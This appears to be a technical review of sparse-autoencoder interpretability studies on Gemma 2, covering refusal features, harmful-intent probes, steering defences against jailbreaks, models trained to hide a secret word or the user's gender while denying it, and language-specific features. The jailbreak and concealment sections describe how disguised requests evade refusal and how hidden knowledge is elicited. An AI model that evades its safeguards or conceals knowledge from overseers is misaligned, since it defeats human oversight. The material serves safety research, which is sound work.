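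A better dictionary might also reveal refusal features that the base dictionaries miss. When Yeo and colleagues continued training the Gemma Scope dictionaries for five middle layers on real conversations, the similarity between the refusal direction and its reconstruction rose from 0.86 to 0.98. The share of the reconstruction's squared length that is perpendicular to the refusal direction fell from about 26% to 4% (1 − 0.86² and 1 − 0.98²). The researchers still used the original dictionaries to find their features, so their lists may omit part of what drives refusal.

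### Refusals that are not about harm

Models also decline requests that are unclear or beyond their abilities. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) compared these refusals with safety refusals in the 9B chat model, using Gemma Scope dictionaries trained on that model. They took requests from four datasets, divided them into 11 groups, and computed a direction for each group from 32 requests the model should decline and 32 harmless ones.

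Adding any of the 11 directions strongly enough made the model refuse at least 92% of both harmful and harmless requests. All 11 therefore control refusal in general, but the reasons the model gave depended on the direction. With the direction for requests beyond the model's abilities, the model cited its limitations in every classified refusal, even though the requests were harmful. With the direction from a general safety dataset, it cited safety or ethics in every refusal. Each result comes from 25 requests.

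The safety and non-safety directions overlap, but estimates of the overlap vary widely. The table shows their cosine similarities. "Unsupported" requests need an ability the model lacks, while "indeterminate" and "incomplete" ones are too ambiguous or lack necessary details. All three groups come from the CoCoNot dataset, and their harmless comparison prompts come from the WildGuardMix dataset.

| Source of the safety requests | Source of the harmless requests | Unsupported | Indeterminate | Incomplete |
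|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix | WildGuardMix | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| XSTest | XSTest | 0.10 | 0.20 | −0.06 |
| SorryBench, crime | WildGuardMix | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| SorryBench, hate speech | WildGuardMix | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| CoCoNot, safety | WildGuardMix | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.55 |

Sampling noise can't explain this range, because directions computed from different samples of the same group had similarities above 0.95. The range probably arises because the directions include differences between datasets. Each non-safety direction subtracts WildGuardMix prompts from CoCoNot prompts, so it captures any difference in style between them. The CoCoNot safety direction contains the same difference, which would raise its similarity to the others. The two safety directions that use harmless prompts from their own dataset avoid this problem, and they have the lowest similarities.

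The dataset doesn't fully explain the pattern, because the CoCoNot safety direction is still closer to the SorryBench safety directions than to the other CoCoNot groups, with similarities of up to 0.89. Topic alone doesn't explain it either, since Joad and colleagues found that every group covered a wide range of subjects. But they did not repeat the comparison using harmless prompts from the same dataset as the refused ones, which would show how much of the overlap comes from refusal.

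Removing a safety direction also eliminated a larger share of safety refusals than of non-safety refusals. In one test, the model still declined 34% to 45% of the humanising (treating the model as a person), incomplete, indeterminate and unsupported requests that it had originally declined, but at most 15% in any safety group. In another test, on prompts not used to compute the directions, 75% of the non-safety refusals remained, compared with about 4% of the safety refusals. The results suggest that the two kinds of refusal share a component, but that non-safety refusals also depend on something else.

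These tests weaken the case for a single refusal direction in the 9B model. Removing any one of the 11 directions computed from individual groups reversed at most about 14% of refusals, and removing most of them had almost no effect. Directions computed from other selections of prompts had much larger effects. Adding a direction can therefore make the model refuse even if its normal refusals don't depend on that direction.

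### Features shared by different refusals

Joad and colleagues also looked for shared features. They ranked features by Ferrando and colleagues' separation score, comparing refused and harmless requests instead of unknown and known entities, at one position just before the reply. Depending on the layer, between 878 and 893 features ranked in the top 1,000 for all 11 groups. Joad and colleagues interpret these as a core of refusal features.

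This count may greatly exaggerate the size of the core. Only a small fraction of the dictionary's 16,384 features fire at any one token, so many probably never fired at the position examined and therefore scored exactly zero. If fewer than 1,000 features have positive scores, features with zero scores fill the rest of the top 1,000. A sorting program that always breaks ties in the same order will then pick many of the same zero-score features for every group. Reporting how many of the shared features had positive scores would show whether this happened.

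Averaging the directions of the ten highest-ranked features for a group produced a direction that increased refusals, while random sets of features had much weaker effects. Some of the top features appear in more than one group, including ones that GPT-4 labelled as concerning harmful requests, missing input and impossible knowledge. Others concern narrower subjects, such as harassment or translating audio.

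The labels of the shared features depend on which examples GPT-4 is given. It associated one feature with harmful public communications when given examples from all the datasets, but with requests for an unsupported type of media when given only requests beyond the model's abilities. The feature could represent a general reason not to comply, or it could respond to some property that both kinds of request share. Testing it on matched requests that differ only in whether the model should comply would help distinguish these possibilities.

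### Safety refusal and knowledge refusal

Joad and colleagues did not measure knowledge refusal, so their results are only indirect evidence on whether it shares a direction with safety refusal in Gemma 2. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about their categories. An unsupported request may ask the model to transcribe a recording it can't hear, whereas knowledge refusal concerns a question the model could answer if it had learned the fact. Even the feature labelled "impossible knowledge" seems to concern demands that no model could meet, so it might not fire on an unfamiliar film or basketball player.

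*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) uses sets of matched prompts to compare the two kinds of refusal directly. It finds that they share a dominant direction, but that representations derived from safety refusals transfer better to knowledge refusals than the other way round. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* also finds partly shared directions for ambiguous requests, missing knowledge and harmful requests.

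This pattern is compatible with Gemma 2 having different features that respond to danger and to an unfamiliar name, and some shared later features that lead to refusal in both cases. The crosscoder results for the 2B chat model fit the idea of separate features for each reason, since they include one set for harmful instructions and another for unavailable information. Testing whether the later features are shared in Gemma 2 would require computing the safety and knowledge directions at the same layer and token, using prompts matched for dataset and style, and then checking whether changing one direction affects both kinds of refusal.

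## Detecting harmful requests and hidden words: features against simpler methods

A dictionary could be useful even if its features are not the units the model works with. Researchers have tested this on Gemma 2 by comparing features with simpler methods on three practical tasks: detecting harmful requests, resisting adversarial prompts and recovering a word that the model has learned to hide.

### Detecting harmful intent

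In a March 2025 progress update, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, several of whom had helped build Gemma Scope, tested how well its features detect harmful intent in prompts to the 9B chat model. A prompt counted as harmful if the user asked for harmful help, whether or not the model refused. They expected features to do especially well on unfamiliar prompts. They reasoned that if harmful intent is a simple combination of a few concepts, such as danger and violence, a probe that uses only a few features should rely on those concepts rather than on accidental patterns in its training data.

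The 4,046 training prompts combined harmful requests from HarmBench, a safety benchmark, with ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset. To make the task harder, the researchers added adversarial text, meant to get past a model's safety training, to some harmful requests. They made other requests harmless without changing their wording, for example by asking only for a word count. A further 3,850 prompts came from other datasets, with different adversarial text and different harmless tasks. A probe that had only learned to detect alarming words would do badly on these prompts.

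At layer 20, a linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on shifted ones. The best single feature did much worse and could not fit even the training set. Probes on five or more features came close to the linear probe on familiar prompts but lost more accuracy on shifted ones, the opposite of what the researchers had expected.

The chat dictionaries' training data lacked real conversations, so Smith and colleagues trained the dictionaries further on the chat model's own replies. This closed only about half of the gap. Training new dictionaries entirely on chat data gave similar results.

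Another test did not limit the number of features. The researchers trained a linear probe on the dictionary's full reconstruction x̂ instead of the original activation x:

| Dictionary | Loss in AUROC, familiar test prompts | Loss in AUROC, shifted prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma Scope | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| After further training on chat data | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

The AUROC on shifted prompts falls by 0.048, to about 0.95. The probe then ranks a random harmless prompt above a random harmful one about 5% of the time, compared with at most 0.1% before. The dictionary therefore loses some of the information a probe needs for new kinds of prompt, though the loss hardly matters on familiar ones.

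Features did help the researchers prepare the data. One of the best features for separating the two original datasets responded to question marks, which revealed that only the harmless set contained questions. The researchers removed this and other formatting differences before the main comparison. This cleaning also contributed to the linear probe's near-perfect score.

Smith and colleagues concluded that current dictionaries do not isolate the concepts needed for this task, and their team gave basic SAE research a lower priority. They still consider SAEs useful for exploring data and unexplained behaviour. They leave open whether the features failed because the dictionary lacks some of the relevant directions or because "harmful intent" is not a simple combination of the model's concepts.

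### What sparse probes can test

Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, objected that even a perfect dictionary might not give sparse probes an advantage on new data. He thought the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they rely on only a few concepts, not whether the dictionary had found the right ones. A member of the DeepMind team replied that harmful intent matters in practice, and that such a large gap suggests the dictionary has failed to find the right concepts.

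Marks's objection applies to the probes that read only a few features. It is weaker against the reconstruction test, because that probe could use everything the dictionary preserved and still did worse on shifted prompts. But the difference between 0.95 and 0.999 is much smaller than the failure of single features, so lost information explains only part of the problem.

Harmful intent could also be an unlucky choice of task. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, made a broader comparison with 113 yes/no classification tasks on the 9B base model. The tasks ranged from recognising basketball players to judging whether a headline had appeared on a front page. (Two of the researchers also worked on the DeepMind update, but the experiments were separate.)

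For each task, they selected the 16 or 128 features whose average strength differed most between the two classes and trained a classifier on them. They then tested whether adding these classifiers to five ordinary methods, including a linear probe and a small neural network, would improve results. For each task, they chose the best method on validation data, once with the feature classifiers among the options and once without them, and compared the test scores.

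With plenty of training data, a feature classifier scored best on the validation data in 14 of the 113 tasks. But including feature classifiers among the options slightly lowered the average test score, so their advantage on the validation data mostly did not carry over to the test data. Features also gave no advantage on average when there were few training examples, one class was rare or many labels were wrong.

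Kantamneni and colleagues then tested eight tasks on data that differed from the training data, for example by translating the text or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. A classifier trained on features often did worse than a linear probe, as it had in the DeepMind experiment.

Marks thinks a fairer test would let people choose which features a classifier uses, based on their understanding of the features. Kantamneni and colleagues tried an automated version of this on three of the shifted tasks where features had done badly. One language model described the top eight features, and another ranked them by relevance to the task. Keeping only the most relevant feature raised the AUROC by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another, while the third task seemed to need all eight. So descriptions can help remove misleading features, but three tasks are too few to show how often.

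### Predicting whether the model will see harm

Yeo and colleagues found refusal features in the 2B chat model. A classifier using only those features scored 0.86 on unfamiliar prompts, while a linear probe on the activations scored 0.68. This seems to contradict the results above, but the two studies define a correct answer differently.

Yeo and colleagues trained both classifiers on openly harmful and openly harmless requests. They tested them on new openly harmful requests and on harmful requests reworded to look innocent. They kept only the reworded requests that the model had complied with and labeled these "harmless", so the classifiers had to predict how the model would treat a request. The DeepMind experiment counted disguised harmful requests as harmful even if the model complied with them.

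The effect of this choice is clear from how two simple detectors would score on Yeo and colleagues' test:

| Detector | Openly harmful requests | Disguised requests that worked | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal features | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Linear probe on activations | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Perfect detector of harmful intent (calculated) | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Always answering "harmless" (calculated) | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

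A detector that recognised every harmful request would score only 0.50. Conversely, the refusal-feature classifier labelled 85% of the successful disguised requests harmless, so it would miss them as a harm detector. The results do not conflict, and they also come from different model sizes.

Yeo and colleagues also found evidence that the features track the model's decision. They had GPT-4o reword the disguised requests to make the harm explicit, then kept the cases in which the model refused the explicit version. Compared with the explicit version, the refusal features were 73% weaker when the disguise had worked and only 18% weaker when it had failed.

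The comparison still favors the features. In the training data, the openly harmful requests are generally the ones the model refuses, so the labels don't train the linear probe to detect refusal rather than harm. Yeo and colleagues, however, had already selected the features for their effect on refusal. The refusal direction would be a fairer comparison, but they did not report how well it performs on this test.

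### Defending against adversarial prompts

*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2026) uses features to change the model's response instead of classifying the prompt. It tests four chat models, including Gemma 2 2B and 9B. It uses a base-model dictionary at layer 14 for the 2B and a chat-model dictionary at layer 20 for the 9B.

Their method compares a harmful request on its own with the same request inside adversarial text. It looks only at the tokens of the request, which appear in both versions. For each feature f, the researchers calculated Δ_f, the average strength on the plain request minus the average strength on the same tokens in the adversarial prompt. They kept features that changed consistently, ranked them by the size of the change relative to its variation, and steered with the top ones:

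x ← x + α · (sum of Δ_f d_f over the selected features)

The sum is the same for every token, so once the researchers have chosen the features and α, the defence amounts to ordinary steering with one fixed vector. They use the dictionary to construct that vector, so a natural baseline is to steer with the difference between average activations on plain and adversarial prompts instead.

The researchers selected features using five types of attack and tested the defence on 12 types. They scored safety from 0 to 100, with higher scores for less harmful help. Usefulness was the average of scores for knowledge, instruction following and fluency. The steering results below use the safest setting that lowered none of those three scores by more than 10 points. The other methods had no such limit.

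| Defence | 2B safety | 2B usefulness | 9B safety | 9B usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.9 | 74.2 | 56.2 | 84.4 |
| Steering with Gemma Scope features | 63.3 | 70.7 | 70.5 | 80.5 |
| Steering with the difference of averages | 60.4 | 70.5 | 70.1 | 80.7 |
| LinearAcT, which adjusts activations in all layers | 56.2 | 72.5 | 60.9 | 82.5 |
| A safety reminder in the prompt | 60.1 | 74.8 | 63.8 | 84.2 |
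| Circuit Breakers, a fine-tuning method | 83.2 | 34.6 | 87.4 | 36.8 |
| Latent adversarial training, also fine-tuning | 91.3 | 65.5 | 99.3 | 60.8 |

The feature method scored 2.9 points higher on safety than the difference of averages on the 2B model. On the 9B model it scored 0.4 points higher on safety and slightly lower on usefulness, which is effectively a tie. The feature method also has more chances to find a setting just inside the limit, because it can adjust both the number of features and α, while the baseline can adjust only α.

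The features had a clearer advantage against an adaptive attack, in which another language model repeatedly revises the prompt after seeing the target's replies. The advantage was large only when the researchers allowed a large loss of usefulness. When they let each usefulness score fall by up to 50 points, features raised the 9B model's safety from 19 to 77, while the difference of averages raised it only to 39. Both methods lowered the model's overall usefulness from 85 to 63. With a limit of 10 points, safety rose only to 25 with features and 22 with the difference of averages.

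A separate moderation service from OpenAI often worked better than steering with features. Blocking the prompts it flagged raised safety on the main attacks to 82 for the 2B model and 84 for the 9B, well above steering at the 10-point limit. Against the adaptive attack on the 9B, using the service to check the model's replies raised safety to 43. Steering reached 34 when the researchers allowed losses of up to 25 points, and only settings that damaged the model more than that scored higher than the service. However, Assogba and colleagues assumed that the service did not reduce usefulness, so their figures don't account for any harmless requests it would wrongly block.

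The selected features do not obviously explain how the defence works. Assogba and colleagues examined labels only for Llama 3.1 8B, where the top 25 features included ones labelled as relating to music artists, health-conscious drinks and Java classes. The highest-ranked feature, whose label was about freedom of speech and assembly, was somewhat closer to the subject. All 25 were weaker in the adversarial prompts, and only six fired there at all.

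Many of the Llama features also had almost the same average strength on the plain requests, about 11, despite their unrelated labels. Something that has little to do with harm may be activating them, such as the request's position near the start of the prompt, which changes when other text surrounds it. The study did not test this. It also did not examine the labels of the Gemma 2 features, so the mismatch may be smaller or larger for those features.

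### Recovering a hidden word

Detecting harm requires labelled examples, which gives linear probes an advantage. Features might be more useful when nobody knows in advance what to look for. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues tested this in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025) by training 20 versions of the 9B chat model to play a guessing game. Each version gave hints about its own secret word but never wrote it or confirmed a correct guess. The word did not appear in the training conversations either, so the model had to infer it from the hints.

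The researchers then tried to recover the secret word from layer 32 activations recorded while the model wrote its hints. One method picked the Gemma Scope features with the highest average strength over the reply and matched them to words using a prepared table. In the version of the model whose secret word was "smile", for example, feature 9936 fired strongly on several tokens.

The simpler method was the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to an earlier layer:

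p = softmax(U · norm(x))

Here norm rescales the final residual stream vector, the matrix U turns the result into a score for every token, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. The researchers averaged p over the reply and took the most likely words that the model had not already written. This method needs no dictionary or training.

They also tried methods that use only the model's text. For each version of the model, every method had ten attempts:

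| Method | Found the word at least once in ten attempts | Share of all attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Asking directly | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial prompts | 17.5% | 2.4% |
| Starting the model's answer for it, before the game | 15% | 2% |
| Starting the model's answer for it, after three turns | 70% | 57.5% |
| Another model guessing from the hints | 95% | 54.5% |
| Features, one guess | 35% | 12% |
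| Logit lens, one guess | 35% | 16.5% |
| Features, five guesses | 55% | 35% |
| Logit lens, five guesses | 75% | 35% |

With one guess per attempt, features and the logit lens each recovered seven of the 20 words. With five guesses, features recovered 11 and the logit lens 15. The five-guess results are not directly comparable with those for the text-based methods, which had one guess per attempt, because five guesses on each of ten replies allow up to 50 guesses per word.

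With five guesses, features and the logit lens succeeded equally often, but the features' successes covered fewer of the hidden words. This may be because a dictionary of only 16,000 features has a clear match for some words and none for others. The logit lens scores every token in the vocabulary, which suits a task whose answer is always a single token. Cywiński and colleagues suggest that features may be more useful for secrets that one word cannot express.

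The best method was to give the hints to another model, Gemma 3 12B, and ask it to guess the word. It could guess almost every word from the hints, so reading the activations added little in practice. The experiment still shows that features can reveal a word the model does not write, but a harder test needs a secret that is less obvious from the replies.

The same group ran such a test in a follow-up, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025). They trained versions of the 9B chat model to give advice that assumed the user was a woman, or a man, while denying any knowledge of the user's gender. Individual replies often look normal, so this secret is harder to notice than a word the model keeps hinting at. The group also trained new hidden-word models and a version of Llama 3.3 70B that followed encoded instructions.

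This time they ranked features by average strength multiplied by log(1/frequency), which favours features that rarely fire. At equal strength, a feature that fires on 1% of tokens scores almost seven times as high as one that fires on half of them. A smaller language model then tried to guess the secret from descriptions of the top-ranked features. Features and the logit lens both made its guesses more accurate than simple baselines did, but writing the start of the secret-keeping model's answer was more effective. Having the secret-keeping model write the user's side of the conversation was also among the strongest methods, perhaps because it had learned secrecy only for its own replies.

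Another approach compares a model's word probabilities before and after the training that gave it the secret. *Diff Mining* (2026) applied this to a hidden-word model whose secret was "smile" and recovered related words such as "selfies" and "photographers". The method needs no dictionary but requires access to the model from before that training.

The hidden-word experiments looked for features representing the concealed fact rather than concealment itself, so they do not test whether a Gemma Scope feature labelled "deception" fires when Gemma 2 hides something. Smith and colleagues mention that Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, found linear probes better than SAE probes at detecting deceptive behaviour, but this does not settle the question for Gemma 2. Researchers could test a deception feature on the gender models by comparing its strength when the model denies knowing the user's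 gender with its strength when the original model truthfully gives the same answer.

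## Features for particular languages and features shared between languages

Language is easier to test than harm or deception because the language of each text is known, and a translation changes the language while keeping most of the meaning. Researchers have claimed that some Gemma 2 features fire almost only on text in a single language, and that others represent the same meaning in every language, so that a feature for winter would also fire on "hiver" and "invierno". There is good evidence for single-language features in both the 2B and 9B models, but the evidence for shared meanings in Gemma 2 is limited and indirect.

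### How to tell whether a feature belongs to one language

Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, compared average strengths. They ran both models on 100 sentences translated into ten languages and scored every feature for each language:

ν = average strength in that language − average strength in the other nine

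They then ranked the features at each layer by ν. For most languages, the top feature scored far above the rest. At layer 10 of the 2B model, for example, feature 13788 activated strongly on Chinese and weakly on the other languages.

Because ν is a difference between strengths, it can rank a strong feature above a selective one. Suppose feature A averages 8 on French and 0.2 on the other languages, while feature B averages 60 on French and 50 on the others. B scores 10 and A scores 7.8, even though B is active in every language.

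Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, instead looked at how often a feature fires. Their method, SAE-LAPE, measures the share of tokens in each language on which the feature fires and scales these rates to add up to 1. It then computes their entropy, as Patel and colleagues did for answer probabilities. The entropy is low when one language accounts for most of the total.

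Take a feature that fires on 40% of French tokens and on 1% of tokens in each of nine other languages. The rates add up to 49%, so French gets 0.40 ÷ 0.49 ≈ 0.816 and every other language gets about 0.020. Each share p adds −p ln p to the entropy, which comes to

0.166 + 9 × 0.079 ≈ 0.88 nats

A nat is the unit of entropy when it is calculated with natural logarithms. A feature that fires equally often in all ten languages has the highest possible entropy, ln 10 ≈ 2.30 nats.

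Andrylie and colleagues combined this with filters. A feature had to fire on more than 10% of tokens and in at least 98% of texts in some language, and no other language could reach half of its highest rate. As they describe the method, features that pass these filters are selected whatever their entropy. A feature that fires on 40% of French tokens and 15% of tokens in each of the other nine languages would pass, despite an entropy of 2.23. Most of the features they selected have low entropy, however. Because of the 10% minimum, the method finds broad markers of a language and leaves out features for its details, such as a particular verb ending. A feature that fires on 5% of French tokens and nowhere else is excluded, although its entropy is zero.

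### Where the features sit and how well they identify a language

Andrylie and colleagues applied SAE-LAPE to text in 15 languages, using the Gemma Scope dictionaries for MLP outputs (65k features per layer for the 2B model and 131k for the 9B). In both models, most language-specific features are in the middle to late layers. Deng and colleagues used the residual stream, so a language feature they find at layer 20 may represent information the model had already computed at layer 10. An MLP output contains only what that layer adds, so it better indicates where the model writes the information.

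To test the features as language detectors, Andrylie and colleagues classified paragraphs from WiLI-2018, a language-identification benchmark. They counted how often each language's features fired across all tokens and layers, and chose the language with the highest count. They compared this method with fastText, a small classifier that uses words and letter sequences, and with individual MLP neurons selected by a similar entropy method. The table shows the share of texts each method classified correctly. The last column is an average calculated from their results for each language.

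| Method | All 15 languages | English | The other 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features, 2B | 92.4% | 9.8% | 98.3% |
| Neurons, 2B | 89.8% | 1.6% | 96.1% |
| Features, 9B | 91.7% | 0% | 98.2% |
| Neurons, 9B | 92.2% | 9.6% | 98.1% |
| fastText | 98.3% | 100% | 98.1% |

For languages other than English, the features identified a text's language as reliably as fastText did. In the 9B model, however, the neurons did equally well, so this test gives no reason to prefer the features to the neurons.

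Andrylie and colleagues also report poor results for Turkish, which seem to come mainly from English texts being mislabelled as Turkish. They suggest instead that the models and dictionaries may handle Turkish badly. The 9B features identified every Turkish text, but only 47.3% of the texts they labelled Turkish were Turkish. With equal numbers of texts per language, that is about 1.1 wrong "Turkish" labels for every Turkish text. Errors on the other 13 non-English languages could account for at most 0.25 of that 1.1, so more than 85% of the English texts must have been labelled Turkish.

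The scoring rule is a likely cause. It adds up firings without correcting for how many features each language has, and English has the fewest features of the 15 languages in both models. A few Turkish features that occasionally fire on English text can therefore give Turkish a higher score than English. Dividing each language's count by its usual value might remove much of the problem.

### Removing a language

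Deng and colleagues removed the directions of a language's top two features from the residual stream, one layer at a time. They then measured the loss, which is higher when the model gives the actual next token a lower probability. In the 2B model, the loss rose much more on text in the target language than on text in other languages. The size of this difference varied greatly between layers, and they report it only in charts. General damage to the model is an unlikely explanation, since it would have harmed the other languages too.

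At some layers, removing the top two French features together raised the loss on French text by more than the sum of their separate effects, which Deng and colleagues call synergy. On Spanish and Japanese text, the effects simply added up. One would expect synergy on French if the two features were partly redundant, so that either could still signal French to later layers after the other was removed.

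Andrylie and colleagues suppressed all of a language's features at once in the 2B model. At every token, they subtracted a tenth of each feature's maximum strength along its direction. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the loss, and a few of their results give an idea of the pattern:

| Features suppressed | Perplexity change in that language | Largest change in another language |
|---|---|---|
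| French | about +10,000 | +14.1 (Chinese) |
| German | +57.2 | +21.8 (Chinese) |
| Chinese | +18.9 | +1.1 (three languages) |
| Japanese | +14.5 | +1.8 (Turkish) |
| Thai | +13.7 | +12.9 (Chinese) |
| Hindi | +5.9 | +6.8 (Chinese) |
| Russian | +3.2 | +10.4 (Bulgarian) |
| English | +1.3 | +0.3 (German) |

Suppressing the French, Chinese or Japanese features affects that language far more than others. The Thai and Hindi features affect Chinese about as much as their own language, and suppressing the Russian features harms Bulgarian more than Russian. Suppressing neurons has smaller and generally less selective effects. Suppressing the German neurons, for example, raises perplexity by 5.4 on German text and 3.6 on Chinese text.

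This edit subtracts the same amount whether or not a feature is active, which makes it closer to negative steering than to ablation. It therefore also affects text where the feature was inactive, which may explain some of the effects on other languages. The effect sizes also depend on how many features the method found for each language, so they do not show that Gemma 2 relies on its French features more than on its Japanese ones.

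### Switching the output language with one feature

In *Causal Language Control in Multilingual Transformers via Sparse Feature Steering*, Chou, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether a single feature can make the model write in another language. They used the Gemma 2 2B and 9B base models (called "Gemma-2B and Gemma-9B" in the abstract) with the 16k residual-stream dictionaries.

For Chinese, Japanese, Spanish and French, they compared 1,000 sentences with their English translations and picked the three features at each layer whose average strength differed most. Their better-performing version used only the last token of each sentence. They then steered with one feature while the model continued an English prompt. The steering strength was the feature's average in the target language minus its average in English. The edit was therefore about as large as a natural difference between the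 languages, unlike the very strong steering in the entity experiments.

They tested the edit on 500 unfinished English sentences, such as "Artificial intelligence is important because". They used FastText to identify the language of the output. To compare the output's meaning with that of the English prompt, they took the cosine similarity between their vectors from LaBSE, a model that turns sentences in different languages into comparable vectors. As a baseline, they gave the 9B chat model the same prompts, preceded by "Please generate in" and the name of the target language.

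| Language | Right language, steered 9B base | Right language, prompted 9B chat | Similarity, steered | Similarity, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 97.8% | 35.6% | 0.509 | 0.277 |
| Japanese | 93.8% | 59.8% | 0.435 | 0.444 |
| Spanish | 88.8% | 78.6% | 0.458 | 0.595 |
| French | 85.2% | 62.6% | 0.395 | 0.477 |

These success rates are for the best of three features at the best layer, both chosen using the test prompts. Luck can't produce rates this high, but a feature and layer fixed in advance would probably do somewhat worse.

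Outputs in the wrong language counted as zero similarity, so the similarity scores should be read with care. Dividing each score by the success rate gives a rough similarity for outputs in the right language, about 0.46 to 0.52 with steering and 0.74 to 0.78 with prompting. By this estimate, steering changes the language more reliably but keeps less of the meaning. Part of the difference may be because a chat model tends to restate the prompt in the new language, which would raise its score.

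Chou and colleagues also compare the steered scores with a similarity of 0.456 between two unsteered English outputs for the same prompt. Because that figure doesn't measure how similar an output is to its prompt, it can't establish that steering preserved the meaning. Some of their examples are fluent, but others have obvious flaws. One Chinese output became a multiple-choice exam that moved on to wind-farm equipment, and a Japanese one kept the English words "It" and "They" before Japanese particles.

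In the 9B model, which has 42 layers, steering early layers had little effect. Similarity was highest at layers 29 to 36 for Spanish and French. Steering for Chinese and Japanese worked best at similar depths, but the results varied more between layers. Chou and colleagues describe the same general pattern for the 2B model but report its results only in charts.

The similarity scores rose sharply at layers 23 and 29, and Chou and colleagues looked there for the source of the language signal. They measured how far each attention head's output points along a language feature's direction. Head 1 at layer 23 and head 12 at layer 29 contributed far more than the other heads, but only when the text was in the feature's own language. At layers 30 to 33, most of the signal came from what layer 29 had already added. This suggests that attention adds some of the language information, which a search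 limited to MLP outputs would miss. The researchers did not disable the heads to see whether the signal disappeared.

### Features against a plain steering vector

Chou and colleagues did not test the simplest alternative, steering with the difference between average activations in two languages. Deng and colleagues used such a vector to make the base model continue a text in a different language. They tried to improve this method by adding the vector only at tokens where the top two features for the text's original language were active. The table gives averages over nine languages, calculated from their results.

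| Method | Continued in the intended language | Loss on other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Plain vector, 2B | 88.9% | 4.9 |
| Vector switched by features, 2B | 88.5% | 4.2 |
| Plain vector, 9B | 84.0% | 4.3 |
| Vector switched by features, 9B | 88.1% | 3.5 |

The switch improved success only in the 9B model, and even there it lowered success for Thai, Chinese and Arabic. It more consistently reduced damage to text in other languages. This follows largely from the design, because such text rarely activates the switch. An ordinary language identifier might work just as well, but Deng and colleagues did not try one.

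Evidence from other models is mixed. Wong, Sajjad and Siddique (2026), in *LangFIR*, cite a benchmark in which the plain difference of averages consistently beat more complex ways of steering language. Their feature-based method beat the best alternative they tried by up to 2.7 points on a score combining correct language with translation quality. They tested it on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 1B and 4B, not on Gemma 2.

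### Language, script or common words

A feature for the Thai alphabet would give the same results as a feature for the Thai language in most of these tests. The same is true of Korean and Hindi, because each has a script that no other language in the WiLI-2018 comparison uses. But script can't explain the results for languages with Latin letters. The 2B features recognised 98% of the Spanish texts, 94% of the Portuguese and 96% of the Italian.

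Common words and letter sequences are harder to rule out. FastText reaches 98% accuracy using little else, so identifying a language does not require any abstract representation of it. (The same objection applies to features that seem to track reasoning.)

Deng and colleagues tested language features on sentences that switch language. They had GPT-4o write sentences ending in a noun, replaced the noun with its translation, and compared how strongly the features fired on the noun with and without the text before it. In the 2B model, Spanish text before a French or Korean noun strengthened the Spanish feature on that noun and weakened the French or Korean one. Both effects were larger in deeper layers. The features therefore respond to the surrounding language as well as to the token itself.

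The token still matters, because the Spanish feature remained weaker on foreign nouns than on Spanish ones. The Spanish context also changed activations on French nouns more than on Korean ones. Deng and colleagues suggest that this reflects the similarity between French and Spanish. The shared alphabet may also contribute, since a French noun, unlike a Korean one, could pass for a Spanish word. With only five sentences per language, the test can't separate these explanations.

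Andrylie and colleagues found a "Russian" feature in Llama 3.2 1B that fired on a Russian chess player's name in a German sentence, where the name was written in both Cyrillic and Latin letters. Partly because of this, their classifier labelled the sentence Russian. Since the feature fired on the Latin spelling and in a German sentence, it is neither purely a script feature nor purely a language feature.

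Labels can make language-specific features look narrower than they are. Andrylie and colleagues describe two Korean features in Llama as recognising King Sejong and the invention of the Korean alphabet. But each feature had to fire in at least 98% of the Korean texts to pass the filter, and few of those texts can have been about King Sejong. The descriptions probably cover only the cases where the features fire most strongly.

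Features for punctuation and spacing can also be mistaken for language features, at least when a method looks at only one language. Wong and colleagues collected features of Llama 3.1 8B that fired in each of 100 sentences in a language, then removed those that also fired in each of 100 strings of random tokens. This removed nearly all of them, typically leaving fewer than five per language. The methods used on Gemma 2 compare languages directly, so they should already exclude most punctuation features.

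A stricter test would be to write Russian or Hindi in Latin letters. A feature for the language should still fire on the converted text, while a feature for its usual script or tokens should mostly stop firing.

### What related languages share

The most direct evidence that Gemma 2 shares features between languages comes from French and Spanish. Deng and colleagues found that the second-ranked French feature was also one of the top two Spanish features at six layers of the 2B model (7, 9, 10, 11, 14 and 15). This explains why removing the French features noticeably raised the loss on Spanish at some layers but barely affected the loss on Japanese. The shared feature may represent Romance languages as a group, or it could respond to words both languages use, such as "de" and "que".

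In the perplexity experiment on the 2B model, turning up one language's features also affected related languages. When Andrylie and colleagues turned up the Japanese features, perplexity rose by 153.5 on Korean text and 43.2 on Chinese, but by at most 7.1 on any other language. Turning up the Bulgarian features raised perplexity by 382.8 on Russian text and by at most 26.9 on any other language. A shared script can't explain the effect of the Japanese features on Korean. The pattern is not always this clear. Turning up the French features raised perplexity by about 10,000 on Italian, Spanish and Portuguese, but also on Bulgarian and Vietnamese.

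*Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) reports similar groups of languages in Gemma 2 9B. It represents each language by its average activations or feature strengths minus the average over all the other languages, then correlates these vectors. At layer 23, languages from the same family, such as the Romance or Germanic languages, have similar vectors. The paper also reports a component shared across families, which it interprets as common cross-lingual structure.

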